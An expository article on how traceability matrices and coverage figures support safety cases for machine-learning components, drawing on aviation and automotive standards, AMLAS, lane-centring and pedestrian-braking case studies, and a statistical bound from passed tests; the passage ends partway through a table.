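# Traceability matrices and claims of full coverage in AI safety cases

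## Requirements, tests, traceability matrices and safety cases

A traceability matrix is a table that shows which tests check which requirements of a system. Engineers keep these tables for aircraft, spacecraft and other machines whose failure can kill people. They often include the finished table in a safety case, which is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. When every requirement in the table has a test and the system has passed them all, the developers can report full coverage. But a missing test shows up in the table only if somebody wrote down the requirement it would check. This matters more when a system can fail in ways that are hard to write down in advance, as systems that learn their behaviour from data can.

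### Hazards, requirements and trace links

A hazard is a state of the system that can lead to harm. For a car with automatic brakes, one hazard is approaching a pedestrian without slowing down. A requirement is a written statement of what the system must or must not do, and many requirements are written to address a hazard. The US National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) describes the usual order of work. Engineers list the hazards and their causes, judge how likely and how serious each one is, and choose safeguards. They turn the safeguards into safety requirements, build the system to meet them, and then check whether it does. If the team misses a hazard at the start, it won't have a safeguard, requirement or test for that hazard.

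Verification means checking whether a system meets its requirements, and validation means checking whether a system that met them would be fit for its purpose. A traceability matrix is mainly a tool for verification.

The matrix consists of trace links, which are recorded connections between two items, such as a requirement and the test that checks it. In its simplest form, it has requirements as rows and tests as columns. A requirement may need several tests, each of which may also check other requirements. NASA's *SWE-052*, an entry in the agency's software engineering handbook, requires project managers to keep links that people can follow in both directions. For the more critical classes of software, the links run from each requirement up to its parent requirement and related hazards, and down to the design, the code, the tests and any defects.

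Reading the matrix forwards means starting from a requirement and looking for its tests. An empty row means nobody has tested that requirement. Reading backwards means starting from a piece of design or code and looking for the requirement behind it. NASA calls an item with no parent an "orphan". The team has to decide whether the orphan is necessary and, if it is, add the missing requirement. Neither reading can reveal a need for which nobody wrote a requirement or any code, because the matrix has no entry for it.

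### DO-178C and the code that no test reached

Civil aviation has developed this method most fully. Its software standard is DO-178C, which the standards body RTCA issued in 2011. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) accepts it as one way, though not the only way, to show that aircraft software meets the airworthiness rules (FAA, *Airborne Software Development Assurance Using EUROCAE ED-12( ) and RTCA DO-178( )*, 2017). The standard sorts software into levels by the worst effect its misbehaviour could have on the aircraft. Level A is for software that could cause a catastrophe, and level E has no objectives to meet.

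Developers first write tests from the requirements, without using the code to decide what the right answers are. They then check requirements coverage, the share of listed requirements that have at least one linked test. They measure structural coverage, the share of the program's code that those same tests exercise, only after that. A NASA tutorial (2001), written for the previous edition of the standard, explains why requirements coverage is not enough without structural coverage. The requirements may leave out some of what the code does, or describe it too coarsely for the tests to reach all of it. Tests written from requirements also cannot, on their own, show that the code does nothing beyond what the requirements call for.

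Suppose the tests for a flight controller cover every requirement but never run eleven lines of its code. The tests may be too thin. A requirement may also be missing, for example because a programmer added code to recover from a power cut without telling anyone, and someone should then write that requirement. Or the lines may be dead code with no purpose, or an unintended function that could run at a bad moment. An engineer has to look at the code to find out which, because the coverage measurement is the same in each case. If more tests are needed, the standard calls for deriving them from requirements too. As NASA's tutorial points out, a tester who works from the code will naturally take whatever the code does as the correct result.

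The level determines how thorough the measurement has to be. Level D requires none. Level C requires statement coverage, in which the tests run every statement at least once. This is weak, because a test can run a line and still miss an "or" that should have been an "and". Level B requires decision coverage, in which every decision comes out both true and false. For the rule "warn the crew if sensor 1 or sensor 2 detects smoke", one test with smoke at sensor 1 only and another with no smoke satisfy decision coverage, but both would pass even if the programmer had left out sensor 2. Level A therefore requires modified condition/decision coverage (MC/DC), in which the tests show that each condition can change the outcome by itself. In this example, MC/DC adds a third test, with smoke at sensor 2 only.

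For a decision with n inputs, modified condition/decision coverage (MC/DC) requires at least n + 1 tests, whereas trying every combination requires 2 to the power n. NASA's tutorial includes an exercise on an expression with 36 inputs. Trying every combination would require about 69 billion tests, which would take nearly 22 years at 100 tests per second. Real avionics software has contained longer expressions.

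Structural coverage cannot reveal the absence of a safety function that nobody specified or programmed, because there is no code to go unexercised. DO-178C leaves this problem to a separate safety process. Holloway, in *Towards Understanding the DO-178C / ED-12C Assurance Case*, shows that the standard relies on that process to supply a comprehensive set of requirements, including everything needed for safety. Software that meets such a set is safe, but meeting an incomplete set does not guarantee safety. Holloway and Graydon (2018), in *Explicate '78*, add that a team that follows the standard may correctly implement bad requirements. They also found no objective in the standard that directly demands proof that the software requirements are complete.

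Even so, the arrangement has a good record. Holloway wrote in 2012 that nobody had attributed a fatal commercial aircraft accident to a software error. That was before the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes, and the record is evidence for the whole aviation safety system, of which the matrix is one part.

### A matrix for a pedestrian detector

A learned system is one whose behaviour comes from training on data rather than from hand-written rules. To make a pedestrian detector, developers typically collect images, mark the people in them, and let a training procedure adjust the numerical weights of a neural network until its outputs match the marks. Nobody writes down what a pedestrian looks like. The National Academies report says that the data specify the component, and that this specification is always incomplete because nobody can collect data for every possible input. Developers can still write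 requirements for the system and test them, so the matrix can still be read forward. Reading it backward is difficult because no particular weight belongs to a particular requirement. Frontier AI models, the most capable general-purpose models of their time, are also learned systems.

Borg, Henriksson and colleagues (2022), in *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe*, published a complete safety case for the learned part of an emergency brake that runs in a driving simulator. They deliberately kept the range of driving conditions minimal, and the case still needed 34 items of evidence. The matrix below is for a similar but much smaller case, which is invented. Its five tests are an adult dummy crossing by day (T1), a child dummy stepping out by day (T2), an adult dummy in dark clothes crossing at night (T3), a drive along empty streets (T4) and a child dummy stepping out at night (T5).

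| Requirement | Hazard | T1 | T2 | T3 | T4 | T5 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| R1. Brake for an adult crossing in daylight | Car hits pedestrian | ✓ | | | | |
| R2. Brake for a child who steps out from behind a parked car | Car hits pedestrian | | ✓ | | | ✓ |
| R3. Brake for a person crossing an unlit road at night | Car hits pedestrian | | | ✓ | | ✓ |
| R4. Do not brake when the road ahead is clear | Following car hits this one | | | | ✓ | |

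Requirements coverage is the number of listed requirements with at least one test, divided by the number of listed requirements. Here that is 4/4, or 100%. (The ratio counts links, so it would be 100% even if the car had failed T3. Assume that it passed everything.)

Suppose the team should have had a fifth requirement, that the car brake for a person in reflective clothing at night, but nobody thought of it. The matrix has no row for it, so no gap shows and coverage is still 4/4. If somebody had written the requirement down but not yet tested it, coverage would have been 4/5, or 80%. The car is the same in both cases, but the percentage changes because its denominator is the number of requirements the team listed.

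Let T be the number of requirements with a test, L the number on the list, and N the number that a safe system would need. The matrix gives T/L. Anyone relying on the car would want to know something closer to T/N, but nothing in the matrix helps to estimate N. Using T/L as a score also creates a poor incentive, because a team can stay at 100% by no longer looking for new hazards, while each hazard it finds adds rows and lowers the score until the tests catch up.

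The fifth requirement comes from real cars. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a US organisation that rates vehicles, dresses the dummies in its standard pedestrian test in black shirts and blue trousers. *High-visibility clothing may thwart pedestrian crash prevention sensors* (IIHS, 2025) reports tests in which researchers changed the clothes and drove three 2023 models at an adult dummy in the dark at 25 miles per hour, with varying amounts of road lighting. The Honda CR-V, which had earned the second-highest rating, "advanced", in the institute's earlier night tests, hit the dummy in 84% of runs, and the Mazda CX-5 hit it in 88%. When the dummy wore reflective strips on its limbs and joints, much as road workers do, neither car slowed. The Subaru Forester avoided the dummy in every run but one, so the task was possible.

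Three models are a small sample. The institute's rating protocol is also not any carmaker's list of requirements, so the trials cannot show whether Honda or Mazda had considered reflective clothing. But the problem probably affects more than two models. The American Automobile Association's *Performance of Pedestrian Automatic Emergency Braking Systems* (2025) found that high-visibility clothing did not impair the systems by day. At night, its effect ranged from better avoidance to complete loss of detection, depending on the vehicle. For the invented team with its four rows, this would be an unlisted failure, meaning one that matches no requirement, hazard or test on record.

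### Three things that "full coverage" can mean

Engineers use the word coverage for several different fractions, and a claim of 100% means little until one knows what is in the denominator.

The matrix above measures coverage as a fraction of the listed requirements. Coverage is often measured this way, even for self-driving cars. *Coverage based testing for V&V and Safety Assurance of Self-driving Autonomous Vehicles* (2021) reviewed 26 publications and found that 12 used requirements coverage, more than used any other kind.

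Structural coverage measures the share of a program's statements or decisions that tests exercise. For a neural network, researchers count internal units instead. A tool can count all of these exactly, so the denominator does not depend on anyone's foresight. *Importance-Driven Deep Learning System Testing* (2020) describes such criteria as a substitute for exhaustive testing, which is impossible because there are too many possible inputs. The automotive standard ISO 26262 calls for statement coverage at its lowest integrity level and MC/DC at its highest. But tests can run every line of a program and still try only a few of the situations it will meet.

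Most people outside the field probably have those situations in mind when they hear "full coverage". The 2021 review defines situation coverage as the share of the situations a vehicle can face that the tests include. It distinguishes this from scenario coverage, which is the share of a predefined set of scenarios that the tests include. *Assessing behaviour coverage in a multi-agent system simulation for autonomous vehicle testing* (2025) still makes this distinction, and treats a scenario as a sequence of scenes over time.

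The number of situations multiplies with each factor added. The institute's clothing trials used four outfits and three levels of road lighting, which makes 12 combinations with low beams. Adding six vehicle speeds, five walking speeds and four kinds of road surface would make 1,440. The effect of clothing on the Mazda's braking also depended on the lighting. On an unlit road, the car slowed by 53% on average for a dummy in a reflective jacket and by 30% for one in black. At the brightest lighting the order reversed, with 62% for the jacket and 84% for black. A set of tests that used each outfit once and each lighting level once could easily have missed this reversal.

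Someone also has to choose the dimensions of the grid. If clothing is not one of them, a tester can fill in every cell and never encounter the reflective strips. In practice, "all situations" tends to mean all the cells of a grid that somebody drew, so the grid has the same problem as the list, on a larger scale. Some cells are also more common on real roads than others. A plain count of cells ignores this usage distribution, which is how often each kind of situation occurs in real use.

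### The matrix as evidence in a safety case

Buhl, Sett and colleagues (2024), in *Safety cases for frontier AI*, define a safety case as an organised argument from evidence: its conclusion is that the system poses no unacceptable risk in the particular setting where people will use it. The starting assumption is that the system is unsafe, and the developer has to argue otherwise. Safety cases spread after accidents between the 1960s and the 1980s led people to doubt the older practice of checking a design against fixed rules, which gave developers little reason to think about the safety of the whole. A file of test reports does not make a safety case, and neither does a checklist with every box ticked. Somebody has to explain why the contents are enough. (Critics reply that safety cases can give false assurance.)

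In standard safety case terminology, a claim is a statement about the system, such as "the brake does not pose unacceptable risk on city streets". Evidence is the body of known facts on which the case rests, such as test results, hazard logs and proofs. The argument gives the reasons the evidence supports the claim, often through several layers of smaller claims. A case also states its context, such as the roads and speeds it applies to, and its assumptions, which it relies on without argument. A defeater is a specific reason to doubt a claim, a piece of evidence or a step in the argument.

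For the invented brake, the argument might run as follows. First, the team has identified every credible hazard. Second, each hazard has requirements that keep the risk acceptable if the brake meets them. Third, the brake meets every requirement. Therefore the risk is acceptable. The matrix mainly supports the third step by showing that each requirement has a test, while the test results show that the brake passed. If the matrix also links requirements to hazards, it gives some support to the second step by showing that every listed hazard has a requirement, but it gives no support to the first.

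Holloway and Graydon found the same layout when they rewrote DO-178C as an explicit argument. The standard's "Trace Data" is at the bottom of the argument, with the test procedures and test results, as evidence that the finished code complies with its requirements. Their example of an assumption is that "all credible hazards have been identified". An unlisted failure is a defeater for that assumption, and a complete traceability matrix does not rebut it.

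Some safety standards account for hazards missing from the list. ISO 21448, an automotive standard on hazards that arise without a malfunction, divides hazardous scenarios into known and unknown. As Borg and colleagues describe the process, developers verify the system against the known scenarios, then search for unknown ones and add any they find to the known list. Finally, they must estimate how likely the system is to encounter scenarios they haven't found, and decide whether the remaining risk is small enough. Roughly half of this process remains after the matrix is finished.

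For frontier AI, Buhl and colleagues sketch a safety case whose central claim is that the model is not capable enough to cause a catastrophe even if it tried. The argument breaks this claim down into capability thresholds, which are levels of dangerous ability at which a company's policy calls for stronger safeguards. The evidence is test results showing that the model is below each threshold. Deciding on development or release in this way is called threshold gating. The list of dangerous capabilities serves the same purpose as the list of requirements for the brake, and a capability missing from it gets no threshold and no test. Buhl and colleagues therefore ask that the case justify the thresholds and explain why a model below all of them is safe enough to release, as well as prove that the developer followed its own policy.

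## Tracing requirements into a learned component

In conventional software, engineers trust a passed test in large part because they can trace each requirement to specific lines of code. A learned component still has requirements and tests, but most of the traceable steps between them are missing.

### Where the chain breaks

*Traceability of Deep Neural Networks* (Aravantinos and Diehl, 2018) goes through the chain item by item. Under DO-178C, the chain starts with high-level requirements, which state what the software must do. Engineers refine these into low-level requirements, from which a programmer can write the code "without further information". For the smoke warning in the previous section, a low-level requirement might name the two input signals, the reading that counts as smoke and the output to switch on. The trace link is often just a comment with the requirement's number, placed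 above the function that implements the requirement.

Such a comment proves nothing by itself, but Aravantinos and Diehl see it as a practical substitute for a proper argument, because whoever wrote it had to think about why the code is there.

Their main claim is that engineers generally cannot refine the requirements they give to a neural network in this way. To write low-level requirements for "find the pedestrians in this image", they would have to divide the task into smaller tasks and specify each one exactly. If they could do that, they could program the function by hand and would not need a network. Developers use networks for functions that people have struggled to divide this way, such as computer vision, where networks outperformed the products of decades of hand engineering. Because the difficulty comes from the function, better tools for inspecting networks would not by themselves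 produce the missing requirements. Banks and Ashmore (2019) go further in *Requirements Assurance in Machine Learning*, writing that machine learning is arguably the wrong choice for safety-related work when engineers can state the exact behaviour they want.

Without low-level requirements there are no low-level tests. The high-level tests remain, as a test set of labelled examples that the developers hold back until training is finished. Nobody can expect a network to pass all of them, since some errors are normal for the functions that need a network. For a real pedestrian detector, the tick in the matrix beside "brake for a person crossing an unlit road at night" would therefore stand for a score, say 97% of the test images, rather than a complete pass. Somebody would have to decide whether that score was high enough.

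Aravantinos and Diehl then look for substitutes for low-level requirements and a software architecture, which give a programmer enough information to write the code. In their view, the training software can produce the network from the training data, the network architecture (the arrangement of its layers) and the learning configuration. The configuration covers everything else that affects training, including the formula that measures how wrong an output is, the random seeds and the software versions.

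| Conventional software | Neural network | What a reviewer can check |
| --- | --- | --- |
| High-level requirements | High-level requirements | Whether they are clear and have tests |
| Low-level requirements and software architecture | Training data, network architecture, learning configuration | Why each group of images is in the data |
| Source code | Hand-written network code and trained weights | Which data produced the weights, but not what each weight does |
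| Low-level tests | None | Nothing |
| High-level tests | Test set | A score, usually below 100% |

Links between a requirement and data can easily be uninformative. If the requirement is to recognise obstacles in towns and every image comes from a town, every image links to the requirement, and a reviewer can't tell from the links why any particular image was included. Aravantinos and Diehl therefore add a "domain coverage model", which divides the setting into parts such as one-way streets and roundabouts. Each image links to a part, which links to the requirement. A part is too broad to be informative if too many images fall into it, and probably too narrow for the data to cover if too few do. They don't define "too many" or "too few". They also accept that a team may write the model after collecting the data, because the right level of detail depends on the data.

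That concession weakens the check. If a team derives the parts from the pictures it already has, it will find pictures for every part and could miss a gap, such as having no pictures of level crossings, that it might have noticed by starting from the requirement.

The link from training examples to weights is worse. Software can estimate which examples influenced a given weight most, but a reviewer still wouldn't know what the weight does. Aravantinos and Diehl suggest tracing the engineers' decisions instead. Each version of the network is linked to the previous one, with scores to show that it improved. They admit that a developer could cheat by submitting only the final version and claiming to have got it right first time. Even an honest record shows only that the network scored better than its predecessors on the chosen metric. The safety conference SAFECOMP rejected their paper in 2019,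 and they published the reviews with it. One reviewer praised the discussion of the problem but objected that the domain coverage model "does not give any confidence" that the trained network will meet its requirements.

Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2021) found the same break while writing safety-case templates at the consultancy Adelard for the UK's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory (Dstl). A team can trace a functional requirement to training data, learning parameters and test cases, but typically not to the lines of code or elements of the model that implement it. The team can therefore show that individual examples work, but not that the requirement holds in general. Suppose the brake passes 500 tests in which a child steps out from behind a parked car. With hand-written code, an engineer could read the relevant function to see whether it treats a parked van the same way.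 A network has no such function, so the engineer has to test vans as well. Neuron coverage, which measures how many of the network's internal units the tests activate, doesn't restore the link, because those units have no requirements attached.

### From a full matrix to a safe component

Anyone who argues from a full matrix to the safety of a learned component needs several premises:

1. The list is complete, so a component that met every requirement would be safe in its intended use.
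2. The targets set for the model, such as an accuracy score, preserve the meaning of the requirements.
3. The tests for each requirement are enough to show that it also holds in cases nobody tested.
4. The component passed those tests.
5. The component and conditions in the tests match those in real use.

A matrix with the results attached supports the claim that the component passed. It also helps a reviewer examine the targets and the choice of tests by showing which belong to each requirement. It cannot establish that the list is complete, as the example of the invented brake showed.

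This is just as true of hand-written software, but conventional development can expose some missing requirements in a way that training can't. Code that nobody asked for, like the power-cut routine in the previous section, shows up as an orphan. A network may also learn to do things that nobody asked for, but no part of it shows up as an orphan.

Banks and Ashmore, of Dstl, compared machine learning with five general principles of software safety. They judged that current practice could adequately satisfy two of them: identifying safety requirements for the whole system, and matching the level of confidence to the risk. Developers had more trouble preserving the meaning of requirements as they broke them down, and showing that the software satisfied them. Because they could not predict the software's behaviour well enough, they also struggled to identify the hazards it introduces. So even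 if a team starts with a good list of hazards for the whole vehicle, training can create others that nobody has a good way to foresee.

*Addressing uncertainty in the safety assurance of machine-learning* (2023) calls the incompleteness a "semantic gap", the difference between the behaviour people intend and the behaviour they specify. The gap grows as the system and its surroundings become more complex, and when a machine takes over decisions from a person. A driver who sees a ball roll into the road may slow down in case a child follows it, without needing a written rule. For a machine to do the same, someone has to put that behaviour into the requirements or the data.

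Reviewing the data can sometimes close part of the gap. Banks and Ashmore treat training data as an abstract form of low-level requirement and list nine things to check about it, such as bias, sufficiency and consistency. In their fictional example, a drone uses a network to determine from its height, speed and acceleration whether it has landed on a rough strip. A very smooth landing in the wet might produce readings similar to those in flight, because the altimeter picks up stray reflections and the accelerometers register little. The data would then contain similar readings with different labels. An engineer who looks for such contradictions could find the problem without a requirement about smooth, wet landings, and might add another sensor. Banks and Ashmore do not claim that their nine checks are sufficient.

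### What engineers in the car industry trace

*Requirements Engineering for Automotive Perception Systems* (Habibullah, Heyn and colleagues, 2023) reports group interviews with 19 people at five companies, held between December 2021 and April 2022. The participants worked on driving systems that use machine learning to interpret the vehicle's surroundings. They broke down top-level requirements in a conventional way. One participant described starting from a goal such as hitting an object no more than once in a billion hours, and dividing it among the parts of the system.

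Breaking down requirements became difficult at the learned component and more difficult below it, where somebody has to decide how good the data must be or how precisely annotators must mark a pedestrian. One participant could work out roughly what accuracy a function needed, but not how precise the annotation had to be, because that depended on how the software worked. Another thought it would be "impossible to capture the behavior of autonomous vehicle with requirements".

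Seven of the 19 participants raised traceability. They wanted links to more things than before, including scenarios and the exact data used to train each model. When a function missed its targets, they found it hard to identify the module responsible, and sometimes the modules each seemed to work but behaved strangely together. One participant asked how anyone would divide up the possible situations involving children to know that the tests covered enough variety.

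Some participants therefore began with rough requirements and refined them through simulation and road tests. This is probably sensible, but some requirements then enter the matrix only after a test shows they are needed. A full matrix early in such a project would be little evidence that the requirements were complete. The sample is small and was recruited largely through the Swedish car industry, and practice may have changed in the four years since. Interviews also cannot show how often a missing link led to an unsafe product.

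### AMLAS and the stop sign

The best-developed attempt to rebuild the chain is AMLAS (Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems), a method from the University of York. *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems* (Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) describes its six stages: setting the scope, writing requirements for the model, managing the data, training, verification and deployment. The team uses the documents from each stage to fill in a ready-made pattern of claims and evidence, and together the patterns form a safety case for the learned component.

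Their worked example is a stop sign detector. Because the car needs to stop, they require the detector to find any stop sign on the car's path in 95% of the video frames taken within 80 metres of the sign. False detections must occur in fewer than 1% of frames, and the detector must place real signs within 1.2 metres of their true position. They translate these requirements into a target for the model of at least 0.90 mean average precision, a combined score for finding, labelling and locating objects.

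The score has to hold across a table of conditions with four levels each of rain, fog and glare, three kinds of lighting, and three levels each of obstruction and damage to the sign. The table has 4 × 4 × 4 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 1,728 combinations, counting any that are impossible, and the training data must represent every viable one.

The requirement changes form at each step, and the team has to show that its meaning has stayed the same. A mean average precision of 0.90, for example, is not the same as finding the sign in 95% of frames. Paterson and colleagues accept this and ask the developers to justify the threshold by showing that it satisfies all three original requirements. Someone also has to complete the table of conditions. It includes rain and fog but not snow, so a team could collect images for every combination without including any snow-covered signs. The table is only an illustration,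 and experts on a real project would probably add snow, but they would have to think of it, as the invented team had to think of reflective clothing.

AMLAS traces a system-level requirement to the requirements on the component, then to the model's targets, the data and the test results. It doesn't trace a requirement to the weights that meet it. Paterson and colleagues write that complete test coverage is unlikely for most real systems, and recommend adding mathematical proofs where possible. Such a proof can show, for example, that fog below a certain density won't change the label on any image in the test set. But current proof techniques can't handle networks as large as those used in many industrial applications.

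Their pattern also begins with the explicit assumption that the wider safety process has found the right requirements for the component. This turned out to be wrong for a team that had applied AMLAS to software that helps diagnose prostate cancer. During use, the team discovered hazardous conditions it had not identified at the design stage. In one, the software correctly classified a sample as positive but marked too little of the tissue on its map. The team went back to its hazard analysis. A matrix built on the original analysis could have been full without having a row for this condition.

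### Lane centring, with the numbers

*A Case Study on Defining Traceable Machine Learning Safety Requirements* (Shahbeigi, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025), which shares three authors with AMLAS, gives a more detailed example of a system that keeps a car in the middle of its lane on a US highway. A network finds the lane markings in camera images, a tracker estimates the car's distance from the centre of the lane, and a controller steers.

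The top requirement is that the car stays within a safe area, with a failure probability below 10⁻⁸ per hour. The perception requirement derived from this is that the error in the car's estimated sideways position must not exceed 0.66 metres for more than 143 frames in a row. The model must then have an accuracy of at least 0.889, a recall (the share of real markings it finds) above 0.910, and a precision (the share of its detections that are real) above 0.995, and must also meet a limit on how far off the detected markings can be. A table links all the levels and, unlike an ordinary matrix, points to a paragraph giving the reason for each link to a component or model requirement.

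Those reasons make it possible to check the links. The authors assume that failures come in runs, with the risk growing by a factor of 1.05 from one frame to the next, and they want the chance of 143 failures in a row to stay below 6 × 10⁻¹⁰. They conclude that the initial failure rate p must be below 0.027, which means an accuracy of at least 0.973. They leave the full derivation to later work, but multiplying 143 failure rates, each 1.05 times the one before, reproduces their figure:

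p¹⁴³ × 1.05^(0 + 1 + … + 142) < 6 × 10⁻¹⁰, so p < 0.027.

The rate in this product exceeds 1 about halfway through the run, so the product is at best a cautious bound. The result depends heavily on the assumed growth factor. With 1.03 instead of 1.05, the same formula gives a required accuracy of only about 0.89.

The authors finally require an accuracy of 0.889, which allows about four times as many wrong frames as 0.973. They say they balanced the stricter figure against validation results and safeguards elsewhere in the system, but they don't report the validation results. The table links the position limit to the accuracy target, and the authors give a reason for the link, but a reviewer could not yet confirm that the reason is good enough.

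The target for location error has a different problem, which is that its units are wrong. The authors require a mean squared error below "0.66 m", to match the 0.66-metre limit on the car's position, but mean squared error is measured in square metres. A detector that was always 0.8 metres off would exceed the original limit but still pass, because its mean squared error would be 0.64. The authors may well have meant the square root. A reviewer who only checked that every requirement had a link would not notice the mismatch.

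Shahbeigi and colleagues start with a simple driving situation and add variations, such as rain, until the set covers every condition relevant to the network. If the team decides that a condition is irrelevant, such as air temperature, it records the exclusion so that a later reviewer can challenge it. There is still no record of conditions that nobody considered.

The study does not trace requirements into the training data or set the level of confidence for each one, and it reports no tests of a trained model. It also warns that probability targets cannot deal with systematic failures, in which a particular kind of input causes an error every time. Developers have to find and remove these failures. The Honda and the Mazda never slowed for the reflective strips, which looks like a failure of this kind. If such inputs are rare in the test set, a model can fail on all of them and still reach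 an accuracy of 0.973.

### Generating tests from requirements

*RBT4DNN* (Mozumder, Toledo and colleagues, 2025) addresses the link between requirements and tests. It expresses each requirement as a condition and a permitted response. For example, if a vehicle is within 10 metres, in front and in the same lane, the network shall not accelerate. This requirement comes from Virginia's law against following too closely, but it is deliberately weaker than the law, so that a network that breaks the requirement also breaks the law.

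The method first labels the training images with the terms in a requirement's condition. It then adapts an image generator using only the images that match the condition, and uses it to produce new ones. A simple check on the network's output determines whether the response was permitted. This gives a developer a new set of tests for each requirement, with every test traceable to that requirement.

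The evaluation of this method covered 23 requirements for handwritten digits, photographs of faces, simulated driving and photographs of animals. For the 19 requirements in the first three groups, the generated images matched the condition 91.9% of the time on average, and the tests produced failures for 17.

Some of the failures pointed to problems outside the network. The driving network often did not slow down for a red or yellow light, but in the failing images the authors inspected, the light was far away. They suggest that a developer might add a distance to the requirement, such as "within 25 meters". Another requirement was to accelerate at a green light with no vehicle close in front. The authors inspected 30 of the failures and found a vehicle too close in every one, so the network had been right not to accelerate and the generator had made bad tests. After they removed some confusing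 images from the generator's training data, only one of 1,000 new tests failed, and that one was also a bad test.

The face results are the most interesting for unlisted failures. The network had to recognise whether a person was wearing glasses, and its six requirements varied the person's hair or added a moustache or a hat. When the authors compared images that failed with images that passed, they suspected that the person's gender, which none of the requirements mentions, also made a difference. The tests could reveal this because the generator varied features that each requirement left open.

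The training images limit what this method can test. Mozumder and colleagues wanted the generated images to be about as varied as the matching training images, and found that they were. If nobody in those training images wears reflective clothing, the generator is unlikely to add someone who does. The method also treats the network as a black box, so it does not restore the link from a requirement to the part of the model that meets it. The researchers leave the question of how thoroughly the tests cover each condition to future work.

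### Standards for learned components

Standards bodies have been adapting their rules to machine learning for several years. In December 2024, the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) published ISO/PAS 8800, a publicly available specification on safety and artificial intelligence in road vehicles. This type of document ranks below a full international standard. Paterson and colleagues still describe ISO/PAS 8800 as ongoing work.

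Aviation has moved more slowly. A joint committee of the standards bodies SAE International and EUROCAE has been preparing ARP6983/ED-324, a process standard for aircraft and ground systems that use machine learning. SAE International's *Artificial Intelligence in Aeronautical Systems* (2021), the committee's statement of concerns, reviewed existing standards to find why they "cannot be reliably used". In December 2024 the committee was still issuing supporting documents, including a taxonomy, SAE International's *Artificial Intelligence in Aeronautical Systems* (2024), which explicitly offers no guidance, objectives or safety considerations. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has published its own guidance, the *Concept Paper*, for machine learning that assists people or works alongside them.

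A new standard would not resolve this immediately. Bloomfield and colleagues warned in 2021 that a team might comply with all the available guidance and still not know whether it had followed good practice, because the guidance was largely unproven.

### The defence of traceability

Defenders of traceability can reply that the standards do not treat a full matrix as sufficient evidence of safety. DO-178C relies on a separate safety process for its requirements, and ISO 21448 calls for a search for unknown hazards. AMLAS openly states its assumption about the requirements, and Paterson and colleagues insist that teams combine AMLAS with methods that address the whole system.

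Bloomfield and colleagues give the matrix a similarly modest role. In their templates, a matrix that maps requirements to known hazards is one piece of evidence that the requirements are complete. A team also needs evidence that qualified people did the analysis, that it covered hazards from earlier experience, and that no hazard needs further requirements. Bloomfield and colleagues acknowledge the main objection to the matrix, writing that completeness is hard to claim "with absolute assurance except in trivial cases". They also asked experts at two workshops to attack the templates, and the resulting list of defeaters includes "Impossible to identify all hazardous events".

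The matrix is also good for catching ordinary mistakes, such as forgetting to implement a requirement, leaving one untested, or losing track of which version of a dataset produced a network. These mistakes can hurt people too, and a table of links is an easy way to find them. When someone discovers a new hazard, the links show which requirements, data and tests the team has to revisit. Without them, the prostate cancer team would have had a harder time working out what its discovery affected.

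A safety case can also include protections against some failures that nobody has listed. Bloomfield and colleagues describe an architecture in which separate monitors check the surroundings, the system's health and its behaviour, and can trigger a recovery. Such a monitor may stop a vehicle that is behaving dangerously even if nobody foresaw the cause. An engineer interviewed by Habibullah and colleagues described using several sensors and algorithms in parallel so that they were unlikely to all miss the same pedestrian. A developer can also restrict the system to easy conditions at first, or decide not to deploy it. These measures have drawbacks, and Banks and Ashmore point out that containing a network tightly enough could cancel the benefit of using one.

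This is a good defence of the standards, but it is less help to a developer who takes the coverage figure out of the safety case and presents it as the result. Even inside the safety case, the question of completeness tends to be left to another document. AMLAS takes the component's safety requirements from the wider safety process, the lane-centring study starts from a requirement for the whole car, and RBT4DNN starts from whatever requirements its user supplies. The Adelard templates leave the question to the hazard analysis, which they argue can count as complete and valid if qualified people follow appropriate methods. That is reasonable evidence, but only about how people did the work, and the prostate cancer team missed hazards even though it had a method.

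To make up for weak traceability, Bloomfield and colleagues suggest more testing against the specific requirement. This gives more reason to think the requirement holds in untested cases, but does little to reveal missing requirements. For hazards that nobody has identified, they suggest using simulations to look for possible accident sequences. This is a separate activity, and it does not affect requirements coverage until it finds something.

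### Case studies by a method's own authors

Much of the evidence for these methods comes from the people who devised them, as Paterson and colleagues acknowledge. Their article concentrates on the concepts and illustrates them with an invented example. They say that existing studies give "some evidence of applicability", but they were still evaluating whether the method is feasible and produces a clear safety case. They also list the choice of precise metrics for safety requirements as an open question.

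A case study like this can show that the method can be followed to the end, what documents it produces, and which steps are hard. If the authors publish their reasoning in detail, as Shahbeigi and colleagues did, readers can also find mistakes in it. But a case study cannot show that the method makes systems safer or uncovers more hazards than another method would. The authors know the method unusually well and choose the example themselves, and often nobody goes on to use the system. A better test, which none of these studies ran, would give the same system to several teams using different methods and compare their lists of hazards with the failures that turned up later.

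Use by outsiders answers part of the objection. Paterson and colleagues cite Borg and colleagues' emergency brake as an independent application of AMLAS. It suggests that people other than the inventors can follow the method, at least for a brake in a simulator. Mozumder and colleagues went further than the others in measuring results, and compared their generator with two existing ones. Theirs matched the conditions far more often, but the other two were not designed to target a requirement. Mozumder and colleagues also trained the driving network and judged the sampled failures themselves.

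The prostate cancer software is more informative, because people used it in conditions the developers had not chosen. Paterson and colleagues give only one example of the hazards that emerged and do not count them, so readers cannot estimate what fraction of the hazards the original analysis had missed.

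## What passed tests imply statistically about failures nobody listed

A failure rate includes failures whose causes nobody foresaw. So if testers draw their tests at random from real use and notice every failure, a run of passed tests puts an upper limit on the combined rate of listed and unlisted failures. That limit is often high, and tests written from a list of requirements usually don't meet these conditions.

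### The bound from a run of passed tests

Suppose a system fails in a share p of its uses. A randomly chosen test passes with probability 1 − p, and n independent tests all pass with probability (1 − p)^n. To get a bound with 95% confidence, take the value of p at which a clean run would happen only 5% of the time:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

With more than a few dozen tests this is roughly 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is very close to −3.

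A matrix with 200 requirements and 20 passed tests for each has 4,000 passed tests in all. If the tests follow the usage distribution, the failure rate is below about 0.00075 with 95% confidence. At a million uses a day, up to 750 failures a day are still possible, though the true number may be zero. Any single requirement has only 20 tests, so the bound on its failure rate is about 14%.

| Passed tests | 95% upper bound on the failure rate | Failures still possible in a million uses |
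| --- | --- | --- |
| 3 | 63% | 630,000 |
| 20 | 14% | 140,000 |
| 100 | 3% | 30,000 |
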